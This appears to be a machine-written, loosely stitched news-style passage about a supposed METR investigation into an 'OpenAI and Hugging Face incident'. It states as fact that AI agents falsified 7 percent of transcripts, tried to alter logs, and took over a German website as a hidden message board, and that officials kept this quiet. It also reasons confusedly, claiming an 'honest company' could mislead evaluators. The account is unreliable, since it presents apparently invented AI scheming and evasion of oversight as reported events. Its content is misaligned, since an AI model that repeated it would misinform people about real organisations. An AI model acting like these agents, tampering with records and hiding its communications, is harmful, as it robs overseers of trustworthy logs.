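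According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were falsified. At that rate, a random sample of ten transcripts has about an even chance of including at least one false one, so an honest company could give a rival's evaluator a misleading account of its own systems. METR argued in October that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as their most important security systems.

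OpenAI also decided which days counted as part of the incident, so the investigation could miss activity on other days, just as an inspection of declared sites can miss activity at undeclared ones. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website and used it as another message board, and that company officials had kept this quiet while dealing with the Hugging Face attack.

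In July, METR had called for a broader investigation that would trace misbehaviour to the training runs that encouraged it and determine whether the developer's planned fixes addressed the cause. METR estimated that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. The brief investigation appeared about six weeks after the attack ended, which would be soon enough to deter a company that needed three months of secret progress to gain from cheating, but too late to stop agents that needed only a few days. Embedded evaluators might notice such an attack earlier, because they don't have to wait for the company to announce an incident, but they would still depend on logs that the agents had tried to alter.
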